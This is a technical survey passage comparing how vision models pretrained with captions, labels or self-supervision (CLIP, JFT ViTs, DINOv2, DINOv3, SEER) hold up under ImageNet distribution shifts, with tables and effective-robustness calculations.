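Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) make the broadest comparison in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Their JFT network is ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer trained on JFT-300M. They matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to equivalents among JFT's 18,000, and built a zero-shot classifier from the corresponding weights in the network's final layer. They also fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracies of both versions and of two CLIP models, the larger of which takes images 336 pixels wide.

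| Test set | CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | JFT ViT-H/14, zero-shot | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | JFT ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 65.6 | 84.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 62.8 | 57.9 |
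| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 59.2 | 68.5 | 49.6 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 58.4 | 77.6 | 36.7 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 58.1 | 65.3 | 73.3 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 68.6 |

The zero-shot JFT network lies between the two CLIP models on ImageNet, so one can ask what a CLIP model of the same accuracy would score under shift. From the smaller CLIP model to the larger, ImageNet accuracy rises by 8.3 points and the mean under shift by 15.2, or about 1.83 points per point. The JFT network is 4.6 points above the smaller model on ImageNet, so a straight line predicts

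$$58.1 + 4.6 \times \frac{15.2}{8.3} \approx 66.5$$

Its actual mean is 65.3, about 1.2 points below the prediction. Drawing the line on the logit scale changes that prediction by only a tenth of a point.

The JFT network's shortfall comes mainly from ImageNet-A, without which it would be level with CLIP on average. It is 6.8 points below the CLIP line on ImageNet-A, 2.4 below on ObjectNet and 0.6 below on ImageNetV2, but 2.0 above on ImageNet-R and 1.8 above on ImageNet-Sketch. The raw gap to the larger CLIP model is also by far the widest on ImageNet-A, at 19.2 points (58.4% against 77.6%), compared with 4.4 on ImageNetV2 and 3.1 on ImageNet-R.

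The calculation is crude because two models determine the line, and they differ in size and image resolution. The JFT network used 224-pixel images, which may have lowered its accuracy relative to the larger CLIP model.

The missing classes introduce another error, because the JFT network cannot predict 27 ImageNet classes and every picture of them counts as a mistake. This lowers the network's accuracy but makes it look better relative to CLIP. If it did as well on those classes as on the rest, its ImageNet accuracy would be 74.9%. If they also made up 2.7% of every shifted test set, its mean accuracy on those sets would be 67.1%. CLIP's line predicts 70.2% at that ImageNet accuracy, so the shortfall would grow from 1.2 points to about 3. The comparison can support the claim that a JFT classifier comes close to CLIP, but it is too imprecise to establish a difference of one or two points.

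Fine-tuning on ImageNet has opposite effects on the two larger networks' accuracy under shift. The larger CLIP model gains 9.6 points on ImageNet but loses 4.7 on average under shift, while the JFT network gains 12.5 on ImageNet and 4.5 under shift. A likely reason is that JFT's classes don't map perfectly onto ImageNet's. Fine-tuning teaches the network ImageNet's class boundaries, which also helps on other test sets that use the same classes.

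After fine-tuning, the JFT network's mean accuracy under shift is 1.2 points above CLIP's. That lead is too small to mean much, because the details of fine-tuning have large effects. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model with two learning rates, one ten times the other, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 under shift. The effect of fine-tuning also varies among image-text models. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that BASIC, a larger relative of CLIP, is less robust after fine-tuning, while fine-tuned ALIGN keeps its average accuracy under shift.

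### Interpolating between the two sets of weights

Wortsman and colleagues also found a way to keep much of the robustness that fine-tuning removes. They average the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the full list of weights in the zero-shot classifier and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, the combined classifier is

$$f\big(x,\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1\big)$$

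where α runs from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fine-tuned). Each weight in the new network is a weighted average of its two earlier values, so it costs no more to run than either original.

If only the final linear layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' outputs. If the whole network has changed, there is less reason to expect weight averaging to work, since averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points gives a classifier no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between their weights. The reason is still unknown.

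With α = 0.8, the JFT network scores 85.2% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the fine-tuned version, and its mean accuracy under shift rises from 69.8% to 72.0%. It gains 4.0 points on ImageNet-A, 3.2 on ImageNet-R, 2.1 on ObjectNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, but nothing on ImageNetV2. Its 88.1% on ImageNet-R is also higher than the zero-shot network's 85.9%. So even though this network never trained on captions, its pretrained weights contain something useful for unfamiliar images that ordinary fine-tuning partly suppresses.

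CLIP gains more from the procedure. With α = 0.3, the larger CLIP model scores 85.1% on ImageNet, almost the same as the JFT network, but averages 77.3% under shift, 5.3 points higher. Most of that lead comes from ImageNet-A (81.0% against 64.8%) and ObjectNet (72.1% against 65.2%), and the two networks are nearly level on ImageNet-Sketch. JFT training seems to substitute well for CLIP's on drawings but less well on difficult photographs, at least for this network.

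### ViT-22B

Larger JFT networks close part of that gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion JFT images with semi-automatic labels from a set of 30,000. The paper tested the network with a label map, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. The label map and the linear probe both use 224-pixel images and the same pretrained weights, so they differ only in the final classifier.

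| ViT-22B readout | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label map | 78.5 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 91.6 | 79.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 94.3 | 83.8 |
| Fine-tuned, 384 pixels | 90.4 | 84.3 | 74.6 | 94.4 | 88.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 560 pixels | 90.6 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

Training on ImageNet labels improves accuracy on every test set. The linear probe gains 11 points on ImageNet, almost as much on ImageNetV2, 7 on ObjectNet and less than 4 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. But Djolonga and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowers effective robustness, because accuracy rises more on ImageNet than under distribution shift. Someone choosing a classifier for unfamiliar photographs would still prefer the fine-tuned network.

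The size of the fall on ImageNetV2 can be calculated from Andreassen and colleagues' published baseline, which has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale. A standard model with ViT-22B's label-mapped ImageNet accuracy of 78.5% should score 66.9% on ImageNetV2. ViT-22B scores 72.5%, so its ρ is 5.6 points. The same calculation for other networks gives the values below. G/14 is an earlier, smaller JFT network with 1.8 billion parameters, which Djolonga and colleagues include for comparison.

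| Network | ρ on V2, zero-shot | ρ on V2, linear probe | ρ on V2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| JFT G/14 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| JFT ViT-22B | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

With ImageNet training, the effective robustness of the JFT ViT-H/14 from the previous comparison falls from 5.7 to 1.8 points, or from about 5.2 to 0.7 after the rough correction for its missing classes. At accuracies near 90%, the baseline depends on very few standard models, so differences of a point between the fine-tuned networks mean little. The drop of 4 to 6 points is much too large to come from this uncertainty in the baseline. On ImageNetV2, the readout affects effective robustness far more than whether the network learned from captions or labels.

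G/14 can also be compared with the larger CLIP model directly, without a fitted line, because both have a label-mapped accuracy of 76.6% on ImageNet. G/14 scores 0.4 points higher than CLIP on ImageNetV2 and 1.2 higher on ImageNet-R, but 2.5 lower on ImageNet-A and 5.2 lower on ObjectNet. Most of the older JFT network's huge deficit on ImageNet-A is gone. The comparison is inexact because G/14 and CLIP differ in size and the two research groups cropped their test images differently.

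JFT-trained models still fall clearly short of CLIP on ObjectNet. The label map may be part of the problem, since the same frozen ViT-22B scores 87.6% there when its classifier comes from a text encoder trained to match its image features. Captions then contribute to the classifier, but the image features still come entirely from JFT labels.

### Small fine-tuning sets can do much more damage

The networks discussed so far were trained on ImageNet's full training set, and most then had respectable accuracy under shift. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on much smaller and less typical sets. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet. Five are the usual natural shifts, and three contain artificial cartoons, drawings and corruptions. For each variant,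 they fine-tuned a network on it and tested that network on the other seven.

Their measure is the raw change in accuracy, with no baseline. If *A*ⱼ is a network's accuracy on variant *j* before fine-tuning and *A*ᵢⱼ its accuracy there after fine-tuning on variant *i*, the score for that variant is

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_{ij} - A_j\right)$$

The overall score is the average of the eight values. The results below are for ViT-B/16 networks with different pretraining sets. All of them had already been trained on standard ImageNet, and the first two were trained with heavy data augmentation. The starting accuracies are averages of the eight accuracies that Hwang and colleagues list.

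| Pretraining set | Accuracy before (%) | Change, fine-tuning | Change, linear probe | Change, interpolated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| Full ImageNet (21,000 classes) | 57.8 | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION's 2 billion pairs | 61.5 | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

The network with the most pretraining data has the highest accuracy before ImageNet training, but its accuracy falls to about 23% afterward, roughly half that of the network trained only on ImageNet. Interpolating the weights recovers less than half of the lost accuracy.

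The number of fine-tuning images matters more than their style. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on subsets of ImageNet's training set, smaller subsets did more damage. Odd image styles are not the cause, because the damage also occurred when they fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet's validation images, which are ordinary photographs from the same source as the training set they had already used. The LAION network lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 16.2 on ImageNetV2, while the full-ImageNet network lost about 3 on each.

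The collapse also depends heavily on the training method. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two CLIP-type networks still came last among the ViT-B/16 models, but the smaller loss suggests that much of their original drop came from settings that suited them badly.

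The benchmark also does not show that pretraining data in general causes the collapse, because the networks with hundreds of millions of training images were all image-text models and the supervised ones had at most 14 million. Among CLIP models of the same architecture that had not previously been fine-tuned on ImageNet, the loss does grow with the dataset, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION pairs to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. Two CLIP models trained on 12 and 15 million pairs lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, but they started with average accuracies of 21% and 15%, so they had little accuracy to lose. The study includes no JFT or Instagram network, so it does not test whether large-scale supervised pretraining is equally fragile.

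The mild losses under linear probing suggest that fine-tuning reduces robustness by changing the features. The BiT experiments showed a different effect, because the features stayed fixed and a new output layer alone removed the advantage on ImageNetV2. Either effect can make a fine-tuned network less robust, so its low robustness is weak evidence about the variety of its pretraining images.

### Variety or avoiding ImageNet

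Changing the readout of a single network measures the effect of ImageNet training but not the effect of the pretraining images, which stay the same. Measuring the effect of the images requires comparing JFT networks with CLIP or ordinary ImageNet models, which also differ from them in labels, size and training method. The comparison with CLIP is still enough to reject the strong version of the image-text explanation, which predicts that JFT networks stay near the baseline with either readout.

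For ImageNetV2, avoiding ImageNet training may explain more of the robustness than variety in the training data does. Training on ImageNet removes nearly all of ρ, and results on CIFAR-10 add a little evidence. Andreassen and colleagues took BiT networks last trained on ImageNet and used a label map to apply them to CIFAR-10. Most had some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. ImageNet is narrow compared with CLIP's training data, so a network may gain some robustness merely from not having trained on the reference dataset. However, some of these networks may have trained on larger collections before ImageNet, which could also have contributed.

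Robustness on ImageNet-R is harder to explain by the avoidance of ImageNet training. The BiT network kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R after full training on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned ViT-H/14 scores 84.9%, more than the fine-tuned CLIP model. Pretraining must have taught the networks something that ImageNet did not. Varied images are the obvious candidate, but JFT also has many more classes than ImageNet, and finer labels could have taught the network features that carry over to drawings.

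A more decisive test would use a network trained on a narrow photographic collection other than ImageNet, with its labels mapped to ImageNet's. If that network also scored about 6 points above the baseline on ImageNetV2, CLIP's advantage there would not require varied training images.

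## Self-supervised models compared through linear probes

JFT classifiers are nearly as robust as CLIP despite training without captions, but they still learn from thousands of named classes. Self-supervised models train without captions or labels. If one is as robust as an image-text model, then robustness doesn't require language or labels in pretraining. The comparisons below mostly use linear probes for both kinds of model.

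### How DINOv2 learns

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained vision transformers at Meta using two versions of each network, a student and a teacher. The two receive different crops of the same image. Each network turns its crop into a vector and then into scores for about 128,000 learned categories, called prototypes, which have no names and no human labels behind them. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, *p*ₛ for the student and *p*ₜ for the teacher, and training minimises

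$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} p_t^{(k)} \ln p_s^{(k)}$$

where *k* runs over the prototypes. Suppose there were only two prototypes and the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss would be 0.55 for a student that gave 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for one that agreed with the teacher. Two crops of a dog may share few pixels, so the student can match the teacher reliably only by representing what the crops have in common.

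Only the student is trained by gradient descent, while the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks' outputs would match perfectly if both were the same for every image, so the method rebalances the teacher's scores to spread each batch of images over the prototypes. Another term in the loss pushes each image's vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

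A second loss works on patches, the small squares into which a vision transformer divides an image. The student receives an image with some patches masked, while the teacher sees all of them. For each masked patch *i*, the student has to predict the teacher's prototype probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{t,i}^{(k)} \ln p_{s,i}^{(k)}$$

This loss mainly helps with tasks that need local detail. Removing it lowered accuracy at outlining objects by almost 3 points but lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.8. The largest network, ViT-g, has 1.1 billion parameters. The team trained the smaller released models to imitate it (distillation).

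### A training set built around ImageNet

The training set, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. Oquab and colleagues started with about 1.3 billion images from crawled web pages and merged near-duplicates, which left 1.1 billion. They then discarded images that closely resembled the training or test images of their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million.

They retrieved images from this pool that were similar to those in a list of existing datasets, the seeds. To measure similarity, they turned every image into a vector with an earlier self-supervised network, trained on the full ImageNet, and took the cosine between vectors. For seeds with more than a million images, they retrieved the 4 nearest neighbours of each image in the full ImageNet and Google Landmarks, and the 32 nearest neighbours of each image in the standard ImageNet training set. For most smaller seeds, they sorted the pool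 into 100,000 clusters, drew images from clusters that matched more than three seed images, and kept at most a million per seed. They also added three of the seed datasets directly.

| Seed datasets | Images in LVD-142M (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet, standard ImageNet | 112.0 | 79% |
| Caltech 101, CUB-200 birds, DTD textures, FGVC-Aircraft, Flowers-102, Food-101, Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, SUN397, Pascal VOC 2007 | 10.0 | 7% |
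| ADE20K, Cityscapes, Pascal VOC 2012 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Mapillary street scenes, KITTI, NYU Depth, SUN RGB-D | 4.4 | 3% |
| Google Landmarks, AmsterTime, Met, Oxford, Paris | 12.7 | 9% |

Almost four fifths of DINOv2's pretraining collection therefore comes from ImageNet or resembles it. The full ImageNet is broad, so this still allows plenty of variety, but DINOv2 had already trained on ImageNet images before its linear probe. The Met seed, a set of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, added a million similar images, some of which may help on ImageNet-R.

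### DINOv2 under distribution shift

Oquab and colleagues used a linear probe to test each network, including OpenCLIP, on the shifted sets. All images were 224 pixels wide. iBOT, the earlier self-supervised method on which DINOv2 builds, was trained on the full ImageNet.

| Model, linear probe | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT ViT-L | 82.3 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
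| DINOv2 ViT-S | 81.1 | 70.9 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 75.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.3 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 86.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 86.2 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 66.4 | 63.8 |

According to the text of the DINOv2 paper, the largest DINOv2 model beats iBOT by 29.6 points on ImageNet-A, 22.1 on ImageNet-R and 23.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. The accuracies in the paper's table differ by 34.4, 27.8 and 24.0 points, respectively.

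But the largest DINOv2 model is also 4.2 points better than iBOT on ImageNet itself. iBOT's ImageNet accuracy of 82.3% lies between those of DINOv2's ViT-S and ViT-B, so a straight line between these two can be used to estimate how a DINOv2 model with iBOT's ImageNet accuracy would do on the shifted test sets. It would score about 57% on ImageNet-R and 44.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, 6 points above iBOT on each, and would be level with iBOT on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The estimate is rough because the line rests on two distilled networks. Still, most of the largest model's gain over iBOT on the shifted sets seems to come with better classification in general, and the rest is on drawings and other renditions, as with the extra training data in the earlier surveys.

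OpenCLIP needs no such adjustment, because its ImageNet accuracy is within 0.3 points of DINOv2's. DINOv2 leads by 12.1 points on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ImageNetV2, but trails by 9.0 on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Averaged over the four sets, DINOv2 scores 73.9% and OpenCLIP 73.8%. A model trained without text can therefore be about as robust overall as a large image-text model, though the two do well on different kinds of images. Captioned web images include many drawings, paintings and products, and LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs may contain more renditions than a collection built around ImageNet. The training objectives also differ, so this comparison can't establish why the models' strengths differ.

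### Students that saw only ImageNet photographs

In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) independently re-measured three of the DINOv2 networks, ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L. Their results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A were within 1 point of the published ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained student models, called Proteus, to reproduce DINOv2's internal features. The students started from random weights and were trained only on the 1.2 million standard ImageNet training images, without labels. The largest, a ViT-L distilled from DINOv2's ViT-g, scores 86.2% on ImageNet, 73.9% on ImageNet-R and 59.8% on ImageNet-Sketch with a linear probe. DINOv2's own ViT-L, distilled from the same teacher on LVD-142M, scores 86.3%, 74.6% and 59.4%. On ImageNet-A the Proteus model is 2.7 points behind, which they tentatively attribute to its smaller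 training set.

A network can become good at recognising drawings from a training set that contains hardly any. The choice of teacher matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compare their ViT-B student, which had DINOv2 as its teacher, with DeiT, a ViT-B that learned from ImageNet labels and a supervised teacher. The two are 1.5 points apart on ImageNet, but the DINOv2 student leads by 12.7 points on ImageNet-R, 15.0 on ImageNet-Sketch and 22.8 on ImageNet-A.

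The result rules out a very literal version of the data-diversity explanation, in which the student's own training images determine its robustness. It does not refute the broader explanation, because the teacher had learned from LVD-142M, and its responses to ImageNet photographs carry some of what it learned there. The prediction target for each image can matter as much as the image itself. Captions are also prediction targets, so they might convey robustness in a similar way, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

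### SEER: a billion random Instagram photographs

DINOv2's training images are heavily curated. By contrast, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, trained a family of networks called SEER on a billion public Instagram images chosen at random. They excluded images from the EU for legal reasons and applied no other filter. A sample of 10 million of these images covered 192 countries.

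SEER's training method, SwAV, resembles DINOv2's image-level loss. It makes two altered versions of an image, assigns each to prototypes, and trains the network to predict one version's assignment from the other. SEER networks are convolutional. The largest has 10 billion parameters and was trained in a single pass over the billion images.

To measure robustness, the team fine-tuned all the weights of each network on ImageNet for 15 epochs. Four of the networks below have the same 693-million-parameter architecture but different pretraining.

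| Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 82.1 | 71.3 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, SwAV | 82.9 | 71.8 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 44.7 |
| Full ImageNet, SwAV | 83.9 | 73.3 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Instagram, SwAV (SEER) | 84.5 | 74.7 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 54.3 |
| Instagram, SwAV (SEER, 10 billion parameters) | 85.8 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 52.7 | 60.2 |

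Goyal and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training generalises better than supervised training, Instagram pretraining better than ImageNet pretraining, and larger SEER networks better than smaller ones. All three claims concern accuracy under shift, not effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the largest SEER network has a ρ of −0.1 against the baseline published by Andreassen and colleagues, so its higher accuracy there is about what an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would achieve.

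The three SwAV networks of equal size are the most useful comparison because they share an objective and architecture but were pretrained on different images. Pretraining on Instagram images instead of ImageNet adds 1.6 points on ImageNet, 2.9 on ImageNetV2, between 8 and 10 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and 15.6 on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, gives more than half of the gain on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

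BYOL, another self-supervised network in the study, weakens the case that training on Instagram images improves accuracy on ImageNet-A. It was trained only on standard ImageNet, where its accuracy is 83.5%, and it scores 43.0% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as the smaller SEER network. A different method and architecture can evidently produce the gain that seemed to come from the Instagram data. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, BYOL trails SEER by about 4 points.

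The team suspected that objects in the shifted sets vary in location and orientation, so they tested whether the networks could identify these properties in simple black-and-white shapes. SEER did as well as the other networks or slightly better, and the team inferred by elimination that its pretraining images must explain its advantage. But rotating a flat shape is not much like photographing a chair from above, and location and orientation are only two of the factors that could have mattered.

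SEER's results are not directly comparable with DINOv2's because SEER was fully fine-tuned on ImageNet, while DINOv2 was evaluated with a linear probe. The smaller SEER network and DINOv2's ViT-B both score 84.5% on ImageNet, and DINOv2 leads by 12.3 points on ImageNet-R and 11.5 on ImageNet-A. With a linear probe, however, SEER scores only 76.0% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning therefore had to change its features considerably, which may have made the model less robust.

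### DINOv3 and its image-text rivals

In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a much larger successor to DINOv2. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared it with a broad set of other networks, using linear probes for all of them.

PEcore (Meta's Perception Encoder) and SigLIP 2 are recent image-text models, each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. EVA-CLIP-18B is an image-text model with 18 billion parameters. AIMv2 learns by predicting images and their text together, without contrasting the two. AM-RADIO is trained to imitate several other networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. Web-DINO is a 7-billion-parameter network trained with DINOv2's approach on uncurated images, and Franca is a self-supervised model trained only on openly available datasets.

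| Model | Learns from | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT ViT-G* | labels | 89.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 | – | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| JFT ViT-e* | labels | 89.3 | 82.5 | 94.3 | – | 81.6 | 71.5 |
| JFT ViT-22B* | labels | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | other networks | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |
| PEcore | image-text pairs | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
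| SigLIP 2 | image-text pairs | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | image-text pairs | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| AIMv2 | image and text prediction | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Franca | images | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
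| DINOv3 | images | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

The starred JFT rows come from earlier publications that used a different protocol, so small differences from the other rows mean little. ViT-22B's probe used images 224 pixels wide, while the other networks received images 448 or 512 pixels wide. Resolution seems to matter a lot on ImageNet-A. DINOv2 scores 81.7% there in this table, against 75.9% at 224 pixels in its own paper, though the version tested here also has a small change in architecture. Smaller images could partly explain JFT's apparent weakness on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

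Ranked by accuracy under shift, PEcore usually comes first among the networks with a common protocol. Comparing models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy is more informative. For two models *f* and *g*,

$$\rho(f) - \rho(g) = \big[\mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \mathrm{acc}_2(g)\big] - \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(g))\big]$$

If the models' ordinary accuracies are equal, the second bracket is zero, so the difference in shifted accuracy equals the difference in effective robustness. The comparison then doesn't require the baseline, which is uncertain at such high accuracies.

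DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ImageNet, close to the 87.9% of EVA-CLIP-18B, an image-text model with more than twice as many parameters. DINOv3 leads by 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, 5.9 on ImageNet-R, 7.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, 5.3 on ImageNet-A and 7.1 on ObjectNet. The half-point difference on ImageNet could account for some of this. From DINOv2's ViT-B to its ViT-L, each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 9 points on ImageNet-A, 6 on ImageNet-R and 5 on ImageNet-Sketch. At those rates, half a point would explain most of DINOv3's lead on ImageNet-A, about half of it on ImageNet-R and a third on ImageNet-Sketch.

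DINOv3 roughly matches the two strongest image-text models, PEcore and SigLIP 2. PEcore scores 0.9 points higher on ImageNet and 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on the shifted sets, a lead no larger than expected from its ImageNet score. SigLIP 2 scores about a point higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet-R but lower on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DINOv3 thus removes the deficit on renditions that DINOv2 had against OpenCLIP. Image-text training therefore does not seem to be the only way to produce features that support this level of accuracy under shift.

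The image-text models also differ widely in robustness, and a model's training objective alone does not predict how robust it will be. SigLIP 2 scores 7 points higher than EVA-CLIP-18B on ImageNet-R and almost 8 higher on ImageNet-Sketch, though its ImageNet accuracy is only 1.2 points higher. AIMv2, which is trained without a contrastive loss, matches EVA-CLIP-18B's ImageNet accuracy but scores 3.1 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.1 lower on ImageNet-A.

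Franca's scores under distribution shift are roughly in line with its ImageNet accuracy. In this table it is 25 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet-A, but its ImageNet accuracy is also 2.5 points lower. DINOv2's ViT-B, whose ImageNet accuracy at the lower resolution is similar to Franca's, scores 55.1% on ImageNet-A, 63.3% on ImageNet-R and 50.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 56.5%, 67.6% and 49.5% for Franca.

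### What changed between DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv3 improves on DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet, 10.0 on ImageNet-R, 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 12.6 on ObjectNet, but almost everything about the training changed between the two models.

| | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the largest network | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Source of new images | about 1.3 billion web images | about 17 billion Instagram images |
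| Main selected set | 142 million, by retrieval | 1,689 million, by clustering |
| Training steps | 625,000 | 1 million, then refinement |
| Images per step | 3,072 | 4,096 |

For the main set, Siméoni and colleagues clustered the Instagram pool at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, then sampled evenly across them so that common subjects would not dominate. They added images retrieved for their similarity to seed datasets, as for DINOv2, and several public datasets in their original form, including both versions of ImageNet.

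One in ten of DINOv3's training steps used only images from standard ImageNet. Over a million steps, that is about 410 million samples, so the network processed each ImageNet training image about 320 times. The other steps would cover the 1,689 million selected images only about twice. DINOv3 used no ImageNet labels in this phase, but it had even more exposure to ImageNet images than DINOv2 did.

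DINOv3 also added a loss called Gram anchoring. During long training runs, the features of individual image patches deteriorate even as classification improves. Gram anchoring keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the network. It greatly improves segmentation but hardly affects ImageNet accuracy, so it probably isn't the source of the gains in robustness.

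A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much image selection matters. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on each of four datasets for 200,000 steps.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram pool | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Selected by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 |
| Selected by retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| DINOv3's mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 |

A model trained on images retrieved around seed datasets scores 1.3 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on images selected by clustering, but 1.6 points lower on ObjectNet. The data-diversity explanation predicts this, since clustering aims to cover the whole pool evenly while retrieval favours images like the seeds. Web-DINO, which is trained without curation, fits the same pattern. It scores 1.4 points lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet but 3.3 points higher on ObjectNet, although it is also a far larger network.

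The best and worst data selections differ by 2.5 points, which is small compared with the 12.6 points that separate DINOv2 and DINOv3 on ObjectNet. The full DINOv3 gained another 6.2 points over the short run on the same mixture, through longer training and the later refinements. All four datasets came from Instagram or included it, so the experiment does not show how much the switch from web pages to Instagram contributed. Model size alone cannot explain DINOv3's results, because Web-DINO has about as many parameters and scores 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R.

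### What a linear probe hides

Every classifier in these comparisons learned from ImageNet's labels, SEER's through fine-tuning and the rest through a linear probe. Fitting to those labels removed most of the effective robustness that JFT networks and CLIP had on ImageNetV2. Measured against the same baseline, the nine unstarred models in the DINOv3 comparison have a ρ between 0.1 and 1.4 points on ImageNetV2, with DINOv3 highest. Once the classifier has been fitted to ImageNet, models pretrained with captions, with labels or on images alone all have nearly the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

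The loss is visible in OpenCLIP ViT-G because LAION reported its zero-shot accuracy and Oquab and colleagues tested it with a linear probe.

| OpenCLIP ViT-G | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80.1 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Linear probe | 86.2 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 66.4 | 63.8 |

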